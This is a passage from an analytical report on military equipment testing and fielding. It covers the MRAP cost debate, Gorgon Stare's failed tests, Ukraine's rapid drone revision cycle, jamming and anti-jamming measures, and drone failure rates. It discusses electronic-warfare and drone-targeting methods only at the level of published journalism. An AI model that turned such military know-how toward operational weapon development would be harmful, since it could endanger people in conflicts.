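Here q₁, q₂ and q₃ are the numbers of light vehicles, armoured Humvees and MRAPs in the unit, and each *a* is the change in monthly deaths associated with one more vehicle of that type. The effect of replacing an armoured Humvee with an MRAP is therefore a₃ − a₂. The other factors varied between versions of the model and included troop numbers, the province and the month.

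Replacing light vehicles with armoured Humvees reduced deaths in infantry units. The economists estimated the cost at $1.1 million to $24.6 million per life saved and preferred the lower end, which was good value by their standard, a commonly used limit of $7.5 million per life. Replacing armoured Humvees with MRAPs did not appreciably reduce deaths further.

By their figures, an MRAP cost about $780,000 over a three-year deployment and an armoured Humvee about $345,000. If a life is valued at $7.5 million, the extra $435,000 is worth paying when every 17 or so MRAPs save one more life than the same number of Humvees would. The Army's peak fleet of 8,500 in Iraq would therefore have had to save almost 500 more lives over three years, or about 14 a month. The Army's losses in Iraq averaged 34 a month over the whole period and were falling when most MRAPs arrived, so there were fewer deaths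 left to prevent.

### Why the two sides disagreed

Gayl (2013), in *Incomplete Rohlfs–Sullivan Analysis of the Cost-Effectiveness of Armored Tactical Wheeled Vehicles*, objected that Rohlfs and Sullivan had not looked at what killed each soldier or whether a different vehicle would have helped. He wanted researchers to review the casualty reports attack by attack. He had also told Breaking Defense that MRAPs made insurgents change tactics, use up their bombs faster and attack less often.

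Rohlfs and Sullivan (2013), in *A comment on evaluating the cost-effectiveness of armored tactical wheeled vehicles*, agreed that a person was safer in an MRAP than in a Humvee when a bomb went off. They argued that counting deaths per attack doesn't account for how people respond to the vehicles. Insurgents might attack soldiers on foot instead, and soldiers who feel safer might take more risks. Armoured and cavalry units that received MRAPs made less use of tanks and other vehicles with more firepower. Counting all of a unit's deaths includes these effects.

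That is an advantage, but the method could understate the benefit of MRAPs, and so the strength of Gayl's case. The economists adjusted for changes that affected every unit in a given month, so that they would not credit MRAPs with a general decline in the fighting. If MRAPs helped cause that decline by discouraging insurgents from planting bombs, units without MRAPs would also have become safer, and the comparison between units would miss that part of the benefit.

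The data had gaps too. The sample covered roughly a third of a typical unit's vehicles, and the economists had to estimate the rest from Army totals. They later learned that the totals had missed some MRAPs, though they thought the number was small. At one point in 2006, their sample contained only three infantry units. These limits make the failure to find a benefit weaker evidence than the same result from a large, clean sample would be.

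Timing may matter more than any of this. Army casualties in Iraq peaked in June 2007, but the Army's MRAPs began to appear in the economists' data only that autumn. Rohlfs and Sullivan found what they called "very suggestive evidence" that the vehicles would have been worth the money in a more violent period. Marine commanders had asked for them in February 2005, before the worst of the violence. The economists' doubts about the purchase therefore partly support the view that the Pentagon should have bought the vehicles sooner.

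There is strong evidence that MRAPs protected the people inside them. It is much less clear that nearly every unit needed them, and the economists' advice to reserve them for units in the heaviest fighting was reasonable. But the dispute was over cost and numbers, and neither side argued that the Pentagon should have finished testing before sending the first ones.

### Gorgon Stare

Before Gorgon Stare reached the troops, the testers advised against fielding it. The system was a pod of nine cameras carried by a Reaper drone. It was supposed to watch a wide area by day and night and let many users view different parts of the picture. Commanders wanted it for Afghanistan. According to the testers' draft report, the Air Force had developed it without formal requirements, so there was no agreed standard for it to meet.

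The Air Force's 53rd Wing tested Gorgon Stare in Florida in late 2010. After seven flights totalling 64 hours, the testers called the images unusable, and testing paused in November so that engineers could change the software and the pod. Testing then resumed and reached 20 flights and 234 hours in all. The testers still judged the system neither effective nor suitable, FlightGlobal reported, citing poor infrared images, unreliability and trouble working with other systems. It struggled to track people by day and vehicles by night, according to a Los Angeles Times account summarised in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *All Eyes on Gorgon Stare*. The testers opposed fielding it until these problems were fixed.

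The public learned this from a leak. Winslow Wheeler, a critic of Pentagon spending, obtained the draft and described the 13 serious deficiencies it listed in *The Problems With the Gorgon Stare Surveillance System* (CounterPunch, 2011). The Air Force's spokesman replied in *Statement on Gorgon Stare* (Johnson, 2011) that the testers had since revised the draft and that the Air Force had fixes for the three issues in the new version. The Air Force expected to field the pod within two months, but only if the commander in the war zone accepted it.

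David Deptula, a retired general who had led Air Force intelligence and surveillance, blamed the test. He told FlightGlobal that the testers had relied mainly on data from the early flights, when many of the problems were procedural. But almost three-quarters of the flying hours came after the pause for changes, and the overall verdict was still negative, which weakens his objection.

Leaving the decision to the commander can make sense. A commander with no other way to watch a road at night might reasonably accept a system that works half the time. But the choice is informed only if the commander sees the testers' findings as well as the promises of fixes.

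Even an obvious fault can persist after such equipment arrives, as it did with Angel Fire, the surveillance system in GAO's earlier audit that worked only in daylight. Its users could see the problem but had no formal way to report it to the officials running the joint process.

### Warning commanders before the tests are finished

American law partly addresses this problem by requiring the test office to send Washington an early fielding report when a major system goes into use before the full-production decision. The report describes what testers have learned so far and what they have not yet tested. Commanders can use it to plan around known faults.

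The test office's first annual entry on MRAPs served much the same purpose as an early fielding report. It appeared when troops were already receiving the vehicles but most of the operational tests had not yet been done. It named the manufacturers that had failed the first round, listed the remaining tests, and included the warning about heavier armour.

Later reports also had some effect. After DOT&E sent Congress a full assessment of the MRAPs in March 2010, Gates ordered more live-fire testing of two types. Warnings sent to Washington do not necessarily reach the troops using the vehicles, but DOT&E was by then setting up contacts in each combatant command and a classified website so that troops could see its findings.

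In 2008 the office also recommended that the Army use data from deployed units to assess every type of MRAP in detail. Thousands of MRAPs were already in use by then.

### Why some early equipment worked

These are only a few cases, and most are known in detail because auditors examined them or someone leaked a document, but they suggest why MRAPs did better than the rest.

The MRAP used a hull that had already protected people from bombs in combat, while Gorgon Stare combined new cameras, software and data links that all had to work together. Maturity also depends on the job, and the Dash was less mature for driving off-road than on roads.

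The order of the MRAP tests was probably just as important. Crews could not tell that a hull was weak until a bomb went off, so testers checked blast protection first and rejected the vehicles that fell short. Crews would notice breakdowns and missing spare parts and could survive them, so it made sense to leave much of the reliability testing until later. Rollovers did not fit this pattern well. Officials knew about the danger and relied on training to manage it, and some soldiers died in rollovers.

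Engineers then learned from continued testing what to fix, including faults that crews had already noticed. Testing matters even more when users cannot tell that their equipment is failing. A driver knows when an MRAP has broken down, but someone watching a blurred picture from Gorgon Stare might miss a man burying a bomb and think the road was empty.

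## How Ukraine revises its drones week by week

When a Ukrainian drone pilot's screen fills with static, the pilot can message the manufacturer the same day. Engineers then change the software or a part, and the revised drone goes to the front. The update cycle is the time between when troops at the front notice a fault or enemy countermeasure and when they start using a changed product. Ukraine has organised much of its drone industry around shortening this cycle because Russia keeps finding new ways to bring the drones down.

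### One fault: a jammed radio link

Many of Ukraine's attack drones are small first-person-view (FPV) drones. The pilot steers by live video from the drone's camera, so the drone needs two radio links, one for the pilot's commands and one for the video. A jammer blocks a link by transmitting noise on the same frequency.

A jammer is usually closer to the drone than the pilot is, which gives it an advantage because a radio signal in open air weakens with the square of the distance. If the pilot is 10 kilometres from the drone and an equally powerful jammer is 1 kilometre from it, the noise reaching the drone is 10² = 100 times stronger than the pilot's signal. *Speed and Risk* (Schwennesen, Hardy and Remler, 2026), an account by researchers who visited Ukrainian drone units, reports that Russian troops with portable jammers brought down large numbers of Ukrainian FPV drones this way before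 2024.

When a crew loses drones, it first has to work out why. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, reported from a 2023 conference that even inexperienced crews blamed enemy jamming for any lost drone. One speaker there estimated that friendly fire had caused half of the early losses. Ukraine's own jammers also interfere with its drones, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. An engineer who trusts the crew's first guess may fix the wrong problem. Some newer control software helps by showing the pilot live interference readings.

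Next, someone reports the problem to the manufacturer. In *Inside Ukraine's Battlefield Innovation Loop*, Buchatskiy and Honcharuk (2026) describe a platoon commander who sends a 15-second video of a failing ground robot over the messaging app Signal. They say that "in ideal conditions" a software patch or a modified part comes back within days.

Small Ukrainian teams countered jamming of the control link with new firmware, the software built into a device's electronics. They adapted two hobbyist programs, one for a drone's radio receiver and one for its flight controller. The military versions, MILELRS and MILBETA, encrypted the link, changed frequency and let a drone use several receivers. They ran on the cheap commercial parts that crews already had, so technicians could install them without waiting for new hardware. Their use spread in spring 2024, and the old jamming largely stopped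 working.

The Russians switched to jamming the drones' video links. Ukrainian engineers raised some of these links to 10–12 gigahertz, where satellite signals help conceal them. Units also flew relay drones, which kept the pilot's station away from the jamming but made the picture worse. Schwennesen and colleagues say these measures have only partly solved the problem.

Other engineers replaced the radio link with a thin fibre-optic cable that trails behind the drone. The cable carries both commands and video, so radio jamming cannot block them. It can snag on trees, and longer-range fibre-optic drones carry only a small warhead. Even so, fibre-optic drones now make up 70 percent of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about 20 percent, according to Vivdych's *20% to 70%* (2026).

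According to *How Ukraine's defense industry innovates at the speed of modern war* (2026), a Defense One opinion piece by two business professors, Ukrainian manufacturers simultaneously tried many ways to beat the jamming and told each other what had broken. Most of the methods failed, and those that survived combat spread within weeks.

### What can change in hours, weeks and months

Crews can change some settings immediately. MILELRS, for instance, can switch channels automatically or let the pilot switch them. Some companies also send new firmware to the front over the air, so a fix within hours is plausible if the engineers already know what code to write.

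Developers may need to collect data before they can update a system. Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones, identifies approaching drones and missiles by their sound. When a new type of drone appears, the team needs about a week to record enough examples to train the software, and then updates all the stations remotely.

Changes to radios, antennas and onboard computers usually take weeks. ZIR, a Ukrainian company, sells a standard target-recognition module, but fitting it to a new model of drone takes several weeks to a month because someone has to make adjustments by hand.

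Columbia SIPA's *Speed & Scale* (2026), a study by graduate students for the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, describes a similar wait near the city of Pokrovsk. This time Ukraine's jammers stopped working. Most covered frequencies around 2.4 and 5.8 gigahertz, so Rubikon, an elite Russian drone unit, moved its drones to around 3 gigahertz. "We took a lot of casualties," a drone operator in one Ukrainian unit told the students. The unit posted an open request for help online, and jammers covering a wider range arrived within a month.

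The students' conclusion that the new jammers neutralised Rubikon's advantage is probably too strong. Their account relies on one operator, and by summer 2025 Russian forces around Pokrovsk were also using fibre-optic drones, which no jammer could have stopped.

Hardware that covers more frequencies can make the next revision quicker. The Ukrainian manufacturer Kvertus told Electronics360 that FPV drones had spread from two narrow frequency bands to anywhere between 200 and 1,500 megahertz. From 2024 it therefore concentrated on jammers that could detect a drone's frequency and transmit on the same one. With such a jammer, engineers no longer have to build a new device when Russia changes frequency within the frequencies it covers. Detectors also have to cover the new frequencies. In October 2026 another company, BlueBird Tech, released version 4.5.0 of its Chuyka drone detector with a wider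 frequency range, according to Militarnyi's *BlueBird Tech Releases Updated Chuyka 4.5.0 Drone Detector with Expanded Frequency Range* (2026).

New airframes and production lines take months at best. The American company Skydio designed its X2 drone to meet U.S. military requirements from the early 2010s, when troops in Iraq and Afghanistan faced little jamming. The X2 used fixed frequencies, and Russian jamming quickly exposed the weakness in 2022. Skydio's staff visited Ukraine more than 30 times over the next two years while developing a replacement that could resist jamming and navigate without satellites.

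Some of the delay comes from how companies work. Buchatskiy and Honcharuk say the fast companies manufacture in or near Ukraine and keep their engineers in direct contact with units. The slow ones freeze the design of a batch for months and test on their own ranges with their own pilots. Many of these slower companies sell mainly to Western governments and have less reason to hurry for Ukrainian soldiers.

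### Who pays for the next version

Brave1, an organisation the Ukrainian government created in early 2023, helps get revised drones to units. It gives grants to defence companies, puts them in touch with soldiers, and runs an online market with more than 3,000 products from about 800 manufacturers, where buyers can see prices and soldiers' reviews. An order typically reaches the front within a week, according to Columbia SIPA.

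More than 1,500 Ukrainian military units can buy directly from manufacturers. CSIS's *How Ukraine Rebuilt Its Military Acquisition System Around Commercial Technology* explains that they can use money from the national budget or local governments. A unit can stop buying a drone that no longer works and order a different one. In the American process for Iraq and Afghanistan, a request passed through several headquarters before anyone looked for money.

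Since 2025, units have also been able to earn equipment by hitting targets. A crew submits video of a strike, Brave1 verifies it, and the unit receives "ePoints" to spend on the market. The armed forces' General Staff meets Brave1's leaders every week to adjust how many points each kind of target or task earns. By spring 2026, units had used ePoints to buy goods worth nearly $195 million.

Manufacturers learn from the scheme which drones succeed, but it also directs equipment to units that are already doing well. About 400 units take part, and the top 50 account for around 70 percent of recorded strikes. A unit facing unusually strong jamming might score badly when it most needs new equipment. Units also earn points for hits, so a drone that falls into a field earns nothing and may leave no useful video. Brave1's dashboards partly make up for this by also sending manufacturers information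 about failures, according to Defense One.

Before the army can adopt a new model, officials must add it to the military catalogue, a step known as codification. Codification does not guarantee that every delivery will work. In March 2026 the Ministry of Defence stopped requiring confirmation of an urgent need before codification, so a company can now get a product into the catalogue before anyone plans to buy it. That month the ministry also began generating its requests for drones automatically from battlefield data.

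Bureaucracy still causes delays. The head of Dignitas Ukraine, a charity that supplies technology to the army, told The Strategist that officials had taken nine months to certify its mobile drone-repair workshop. Columbia SIPA found that Brave1 had been slow to list ground robots, and that units still bought the vast majority of their systems outside it. Money is also short, and in 2025 about 60 percent of the defence industry's capacity had no orders.

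Soldiers often revise their drones without going through the manufacturer. Many units have their own workshops because conditions can change too quickly to go back and forth with a company. One regiment's research team designed and launched two products in four months.

New ideas often start in the units as well. In CSIS's *Adapting Under Fire* (2026), the air-defence officer Oleksandr Vorobiov recalls a meeting at which a senior commander asked who believed small interceptor drones could stop Shaheds, the long-range attack drones Russia sends against Ukrainian cities. Vorobiov, a junior lieutenant in a room of colonels, was the only one to raise his hand. Interceptors have since become a major part of Ukraine's air defence.

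### Training drones to recognise targets

A drone can also get past a jammer by flying the last part of an attack without the pilot. Russian troops often protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that reach about 200 to 300 metres. If the pilot confirms a target and the drone's software locks onto it from beyond that range, the software can keep following the target in the camera image after the radio link fails.

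CSIS reports that the distance at which software can recognise a target has grown from 300 metres to an average of about 1 kilometre in combat, and up to 2 kilometres in the best conditions. The increase matters because a drone 300 metres from its target may already be inside the jammed area, whereas at 1 kilometre it still has at least 700 metres to fly before the jamming starts.

CSIS's report draws on interviews with Ukrainian officers and companies that sell this software, and describes the technology as of about the end of 2024. According to the report, autonomous navigation raises the share of successful attacks from about 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. But highly skilled pilots already succeeded 30–50 percent of the time, so their success rate would roughly double.

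Recognition software needs constant updates because the enemy changes what a target looks like, using methods such as nets, camouflage and inflatable decoys. A team in the Ministry of Defence has built a large shared collection of labelled battlefield images. A drone company can ask for footage that matches its drone's camera and flying height, then train its model inside the ministry's protected system.

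The team keeps a separate set of images to test its models. If a model has learned to find a certain tank, the set includes that tank in other colours, behind bushes and under netting. Developers can see how often the model goes wrong before they send it to the front. In January 2026 Brave1 opened a similar service, the Dataroom, built with technology from the American company Palantir. Two months later, Ukraine announced that foreign partners and companies too could access combat data.

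### How long the cycle takes

Published figures for how quickly Ukraine revises its drones range from two days to seven months, partly because they describe different things. The two-day figure comes from a commentary in Defense Daily, a trade publication. Oleksandr Yakovenko, whose company makes up to 100,000 FPV drones a month, gave a weekly figure in reply to a German arms executive who had dismissed Ukrainian drone-making as "playing with Legos". CEPA, a think tank in Washington, collected estimates from two outside observers, the analyst Samuel Bendett and the journalist David Kirichenko. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian troops lay out what defense companies get wrong—and right* (2026) reports estimates from soldiers at a Kyiv conference.

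| Who gives the figure | Time | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Commentary in Defense Daily | 48–72 hours | How fast updates "must ship" |
| Yakovenko, drone manufacturer | One week | How often Ukrainian companies revise products |
| Columbia SIPA | Up to seven days on average | Delivery of an order from Brave1 |
| The Strategist | Seven months in 2022, four to six weeks by early 2025 | How long new technology stayed in service |
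| Bendett, in CEPA | Two weeks to three months | New drones and defences on both sides |
| Kirichenko, in CEPA | Usually a few months, sometimes a few weeks | Adaptation and countermeasure |
| Soldiers, in Euromaidan Press | Three to four months | Time a company has to make its technology work |
| Schwennesen and colleagues | Six months on average | The whole innovation cycle |

The 48-to-72-hour figure is a recommendation, and nobody appears to have measured it. The seven-day figure covers products that already exist, so it leaves out the time engineers spend finding and fixing a fault.

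Yakovenko's weekly figure may be accurate, but it only counts revisions. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine built the defense industry of the future while fighting for survival* cites an industry report that some companies revised their main products more than 100 times in a year, or about twice a week. A company could do that and still take months to fix each fault. If it is always working on 26 fixes that take 13 weeks each, it releases two a week on average, but every crew waits three months for the fix it asked for.

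Larger changes seem to take about half a year. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026) counts eight phases of drone development over four years, or one every six months. For an ordinary change to a radio or antenna, Bendett's range of two weeks to three months is probably the best estimate, partly because Bendett was not selling drones.

Some equipment stays effective much longer than the figures from The Strategist suggest. When Ukrainian crews began hunting drones with interceptors, sceptics expected the Russians to make the interceptors useless within a month. They still worked nearly two years later, an organiser of the effort says in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Ukraine's front line became a laboratory for drone innovation*.

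Independent measurements of Ukrainian drones are hard to find. Evidence about Russian drones is better, because Ukrainian analysts take apart the wreckage and can often tell when a new part first appeared.

### What the wreckage shows about Russia

Russia builds its own version of the Shahed, called the Geran, and has been changing it since 2022. CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* uses recovered drones to date the changes. The record is clearest for the antennas that receive satellite navigation signals.

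An antenna with several elements can cancel interference from particular directions. According to CSIS, it can resist one fewer source of jamming than it has elements, so four elements can resist three jammers. Gerans had four elements in 2023, eight arranged in a circle by January 2025, and 16 by that March. Another 16-element design followed three months later, so by then new versions were appearing every two or three months.

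CSIS says the Russian cycle takes weeks. Its most precise evidence is a Geran that Ukrainian forces shot down on 15 October 2025, one week after workers installed its satellite receiver. That interval shows how quickly a finished drone reached the front, but it is little evidence of how long engineers took to design the receiver.

One episode suggests a slower response. Ukraine's interception rate for Gerans rose from 77 percent in February 2024 to 97 percent in May. An apparent Russian technical report attributed this to an eight-element antenna that was actually two four-element units side by side, and recommended a circular layout. Gerans were using a circular antenna by January 2025, about eight months after the interception rate peaked. That gap is only a rough measure of the response time, because CSIS is not sure that Gerans ever carried the faulty design.

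Russia also tries out improvised parts in combat. In November 2023 a Geran flew with a mobile-phone modem in a 3D-printed box taped to its tail, probably to report where Ukrainian defences were. By June 2025 almost all Gerans carried a standard version. A Starlink satellite terminal appeared on one drone in 2024 but never became standard. Russia was quicker to adopt radios that let drones relay signals to one another, which first appeared in summer 2025 and were in use on every series of Geran by early 2026.

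Ukrainians and outside researchers often describe Russia as slow to start and quick to mass-produce. Schwennesen and colleagues give the example of a Russian developer who saw the need for encrypted drone radios in 2023, before Ukraine had widely adopted its own. Russian procurement officials derided the resulting system, and the army kept using poorly configured civilian radios, which Ukrainian jammers could take over. DGAP, a German foreign policy institute, also says that Russia's state-run defence industry leaves little room for ideas from below.

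The pattern has exceptions. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Drone Innovations are Likely Achieving Effects of Battlefield Air Interdiction* (2025) reports that Russian forces were using fibre-optic drones effectively from mid-2024, and extended their reach from about 7 kilometres in early spring 2025 to about 20 that summer. Production grew as quickly. Euronews (2026) reports that Russia was making 6,000 or more of a single fibre-optic model a month by 2025. Rubikon and the Geran factories also show that parts of the Russian system can change quickly when their engineers hear directly from the front.

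Ukraine has to keep revising its equipment because Russia does the same. According to officials and experts cited in *Russia is giving its drones bigger antennas to beat Ukrainian jamming* (Livingstone, 2026), by November 2026 Ukraine needed roughly twice as many jammers to stop each upgraded Shahed. Doubling the number of antenna elements would have about that effect. *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (Murdoch, 2026) reports that some Gerans can now also navigate by comparing the ground below with stored images. Jamming satellite signals does much less against those drones, however many jammers Ukraine has.

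Jet engines have caused the most trouble. Ukraine learned to shoot down up to 90 percent of propeller-driven Shaheds, partly with interceptors that could fly faster than 200 kilometres an hour. Russia's first jet version used the old airframe, which was too weak for the higher speed, so engineers designed a stronger one and factories changed their production lines. The resulting Geran-4 appeared in 2026 and can reach about 500 kilometres an hour.

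Russia's use of jet drones rose sixfold over three months that summer, according to Ukrainian military data in Digi.no's *Russiske jetdrevne droner skaper store problemer for Ukraina*. Maksym Zhorin, deputy commander of Ukraine's 3rd Army Corps, said that Ukraine had completely lost the initiative and did not know what to do about them. The air force's deputy commander expected that new weapons that could stop them would arrive soon. The first jet-powered Shahed had appeared over Ukraine in January 2024, more than two years before the surge.

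## Faults that reach the Ukrainian front, and the testing that remains

Pilots have to fly early versions of these drones, and some barely work. In early 2025 a pilot with the call sign Spring, from the Ukrainian National Guard's Typhoon drone unit, began testing a fixed-wing attack drone that had already gone to the front for combat. "In every sortie, everything that could go wrong went wrong," the pilot says in Business Insider's *Not All Mid-Range Drones, Ukraine’s New Ace, Arrive War-Ready* (2026). The camera feed cut out, the software stalled before take-off and the batteries failed. Sometimes the drone stopped responding to the controls a few minutes into a flight.

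Engineers look for faults like these in developmental testing, and they don't need a war to find them. A battery that fails in combat will usually fail over an ordinary airfield too. In effect, Spring's unit did this testing for the manufacturer.

Spring has since tested more than ten kinds of mid-range drone, mostly Ukrainian. They cost between $1,000 and $15,000 each, and the ones she specialises in fly 40 to 60 kilometres. A failed attack at that distance also wastes about an hour of flying time, and if the drone comes down intact, Russian engineers can copy it. Her targets include outposts where Russian pilots fly drones against Ukrainian troops, and those pilots can keep attacking after a failed strike.

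The first drone did become useful. Its manufacturer changed it so much that people now consider it a new system, and other pilots are hitting targets with it.

Other faults come from the factory. In Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026), a drone crew commander with the call sign Mukha says a vehicle made three or four runs under fire to deliver fibre-optic drones that turned out to be defective. Nobody was hurt, but the crew had to haul the drones back out and return with working ones.

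The spool of cable is often the weak point of these fibre-optic drones. To save weight, manufacturers use bare fibre without the protective sheath of an internet cable, and a kink, an uneven layer or too much tension on the reel ruins the fibre. Russia orders ready-wound spools from China. Most Ukrainian makers wind their own on homemade machines, which they have to recalibrate for each new drone model, so frequent design changes can introduce faults. A momentary power cut can also spoil a whole batch if the factory has no backup supply.

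Some bad deliveries have nothing to do with haste. Ukraine's security service, the SSU, accused the head of one company of fitting poor cameras and video transmitters to drones under a 1,000-drone contract, and of stealing almost a third of the 16.4 million hryvnias ($395,000) that a town council had agreed to pay.

### How many drones fail, and why

In September 2025 Serhii Sternenko, a prominent volunteer, claimed that up to 60 percent of the FPV drones the state had bought were unusable or needed rework, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Up to 60% of state-ordered FPV drones unusable or require reworking* (2025). He blamed deliveries that took one to six months and the General Staff, which he said chose models without caring about their characteristics. The Ministry of Defence said the same day that a new purchasing procedure had saved more than 500 million hryvnias, according to NV's *Most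 government-ordered FPV drones are unusable or need overhaul, Sternenko says*. Those savings do not address his complaint about quality, and low prices may make quality worse if manufacturers compete by fitting cheaper cameras.

Sternenko's figure probably mixes broken drones with outdated ones. A battalion commander explains the difference in LB.ua's *We have to invest our own funds* (2025). If a brigade receives 10,000 drones, it may fly the first hundred successfully before the enemy finds a countermeasure. The rest, which worked when they left the factory, then sit in a warehouse waiting for new radios.

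The Third Separate Assault Brigade checks every drone it receives and modifies half of them, a share close to Sternenko's figure. Much of this work is changing transmitters or matching drones to local frequencies and the unit's ground equipment, so a modified drone was not necessarily defective.

The most useful breakdown comes from Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer who kept count during six months on a Ukrainian FPV team in 2024 and 2025. *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025) reports that a quarter of the drones had a fault that prevented take-off, usually in the radio receiver or the video transmitter. The drone hit its intended target and exploded in 43 percent of the sorties the team flew. Together, these figures give a rough idea of what happened to every 100 drones the team received.

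| What happened | Drones out of 100 | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Could not take off | 25 | Defect |
| Hit the target, but the warhead did not explode | 8 | Defect |
| Lost to Russian jamming | 23 | Enemy |
| Lost to Ukrainian jamming without warning | 2 | Poor coordination |
| Lost to interference from another drone | 2 | Crowded frequencies |
| Failed for other reasons | 8 | Dead batteries, pilot error, obstacles |
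| Hit the target and exploded | 32 | |

On these numbers, the team lost about 33 of every hundred drones to defects, more than it lost to Russian jammers. The true figure is somewhat lower because technicians could fix some of the grounded drones with a software update. The "other reasons" row is what remains after subtracting the rest, and the calculation assumes that each failure had only one cause. The count comes from one team in one sector, and radios and cables have improved since.

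Weather hardly appears in the table because it mostly keeps drones on the ground. When Jajcay included missions the team had to turn down because of weather, technical problems or jamming, the success rate fell to between 20 and 30 percent.

Pilot error is harder to establish. Even experienced pilots routinely crashed into trees and power lines, Jajcay says, and most of those he met had skipped the standard five-week course and learned on the job. Urgency had shortened training as well as testing. Manufacturers have an interest in blaming pilots, and about half of them do, according to Kyrylo Veres, a drone regiment commander who invites them to come and fly the drones themselves.

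In December 2024, Robert Brovdi, then the commander of another drone regiment, estimated that 20 to 40 percent of FPV drones on both sides struck a target on video, according to Ukrinform's *Efficiency of FPV drone use by AFU, Russian forces*. Jajcay's figure of 32 percent falls within that range.

A low hit rate can result from strong air defences rather than bad equipment. Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* summarises research by RUSI, a British defence institute, which found that when Ukraine sends 100 to 150 long-range drones at a well-defended site in Russia, only about 10 get through. Air defences stop most of the others, and Ukraine sends so many partly to exhaust those defences.

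### Who does the testing now

Ukraine still tests drones before buying them in quantity. The Ministry of Defence runs regular field trials with Brave1, and Defence Minister Mykhailo Fedorov told UNN that the ministry was writing a separate test method for each class of drone. Manufacturers can enter products the state has not yet contracted for. If a drone performs well, the ministry starts arranging a contract immediately.

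In one trial, 14 drones had to fly 10 kilometres through jamming, drop munitions on a target and return. Euromaidan Press reports that several passed and that the military told the makers of other drones what to improve. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Tests New Strike Drones With 40+ km Range* reports that Brave1 planned three rounds of tests for strike drones with a range of 40 kilometres or more, with time after each round for manufacturers to change their designs. More than ten teams brought drones to the first round.

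These trials resemble a small, quick version of American operational testing. They are good for rejecting drones that cannot cope with jamming at all, but a few flights give little evidence of how often a drone will fail. The Bulava, a strike drone from the Ukrainian company DeViro, hit its target in all five launches near Pokrovsk under heavy jamming, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s Bulava middle-strike drone trialed in Donetsk*. A drone that hits only 55 percent of the time would still hit five out of five in about one in twenty such trials (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). The result also cannot show whether Bulavas built later will be as well made as the five tested.

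Manufacturers test on their own ranges too, and soldiers are scathing about the results. "What flies in Kyiv doesn't fly in Pokrovsk," Taras Chmut, who directs the military charity Come Back Alive, told a conference panel covered by LB.ua. Veres added that even a stool flies in Kyiv, and asked companies to come at least as far as Kramatorsk, a city near the front. Some manufacturers reply that they did test against jammers, but their jammers may use different frequencies or less power than the Russian ones. Yevheniya Zakrevska, a drone operator, complained that companies were still offering aircraft that could not fly without GPS, although it had been unreliable within 30 kilometres of the launch site for years.

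Units therefore do much of the testing themselves. Spring first tests drones on a practice range, making up to 11 flights a day of 30 to 80 minutes each. She then takes the drones that pass to the front for more trials. Some are ready after a few flights and others need dozens. She told Business Insider that she does everything she can to keep drones from irresponsible manufacturers away from her unit's combat crews.

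| Check | What it is good at finding | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| State trials with Brave1 | Models that cannot handle distance or jamming | The state runs them; manufacturers bring the drones |
| Manufacturers' own tests | Assembly faults and basic flight problems | The manufacturer |
| Inspection and rebuilding by units | Bad individual drones, wrong frequencies | The unit's budget, donors and sometimes soldiers |
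| Trials at the front | Failures under real jamming | The unit, in lost drones and pilots' time |

Rebuilding a drone is usually worth the money for a unit, since a new part might cost 4,000 hryvnias and the drone 20,000 to 25,000. A unit with its own budget can also make the manufacturer pay. Veres's regiment has agreements under which companies rework outdated products for free, and it stops buying from those that refuse. A brigade that relies on drones from the state has less leverage.

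George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War told Business Insider that Ukraine's open competition had tremendous benefits but also attracted many companies without good products. Sorting through them takes up the time of people who are already fighting, often experienced combat pilots.

### The warheads that stayed weak

Not every part improves with this kind of feedback. Brovdi, who now commands all of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, published video of a strike on a Russian army command post in Kadiivka, about 55 kilometres behind the front. His forces used six FP-2 drones, each with a 100-kilogram warhead, to destroy one building. In Defence Blog's *Ukraine’s top drone commander calls out warhead quality problems*, he says two should have been enough if the warheads had performed as specified, and calls weak warheads a "constant problem".

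One building is weak evidence for a claim about a whole industry, and the estimate of two drones is Brovdi's own. But he is responsible for the results of these strikes, and commanders rarely criticize their own suppliers in public during a war. In December 2024 he had already listed duds among the reasons FPV drones failed, and Jajcay counted duds in about 10 percent of sorties.

Fire Point, which makes the FP-2, buys its warheads from other companies. Its co-founder Denis Shtilerman has said that quality control is strict and that one warhead in every twenty is cut open to check the batch. If a batch of 200 contained 20 bad warheads, inspectors would open 10 and find nothing wrong about one time in three. Cutting open a warhead can reveal a crack or a gap in the filling, but measuring how much of a building the explosion will bring down requires detonating a sample against solid targets.

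This helps explain why weekly revision does not fix the problem. A jammed radio is obvious to the pilot, but a weak warhead is harder to diagnose because the drone is destroyed and the pilot sees only smoke. The company that receives the complaint may not have made the warhead. Brovdi asked warhead manufacturers to set up direct contact with combat units, which suggests that they lacked the feedback other drone makers rely on. Even with better feedback, units cannot make an explosive stronger with a software update.

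### Helsing's HX-2

Foreign companies have had trouble too. Helsing, a German start-up, supplies Ukraine with attack drones at the German government's expense. Its first model, the HF-1, was a fairly simple drone developed with a Ukrainian manufacturer. In early 2025 Helsing announced 6,000 of a faster successor, the HX-2. The HX-2 uses AI to find targets and, once the pilot has confirmed one, to keep flying towards it.

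In January 2026 Bloomberg reported that Ukraine had paused further orders of the HX-2, a drone made by the German company Helsing. Bloomberg's sources described trouble at take-off, missing AI components and jamming that cut the link between drone and pilot (Kutielieva and Balachuk, *Ukraine pauses further orders of German Helsing drones after test problems*, 2026). Some of these details came from a German Defence Ministry presentation dated 20 November 2025. According to the presentation, only 25 percent of the HX-2s took off in tests with Ukraine's 14th Brigade, partly because of mechanical problems with the catapult (bb.lv, *Ukraine Suspends Orders for German HX-2 Drones After Frontline Issues*, 2026).

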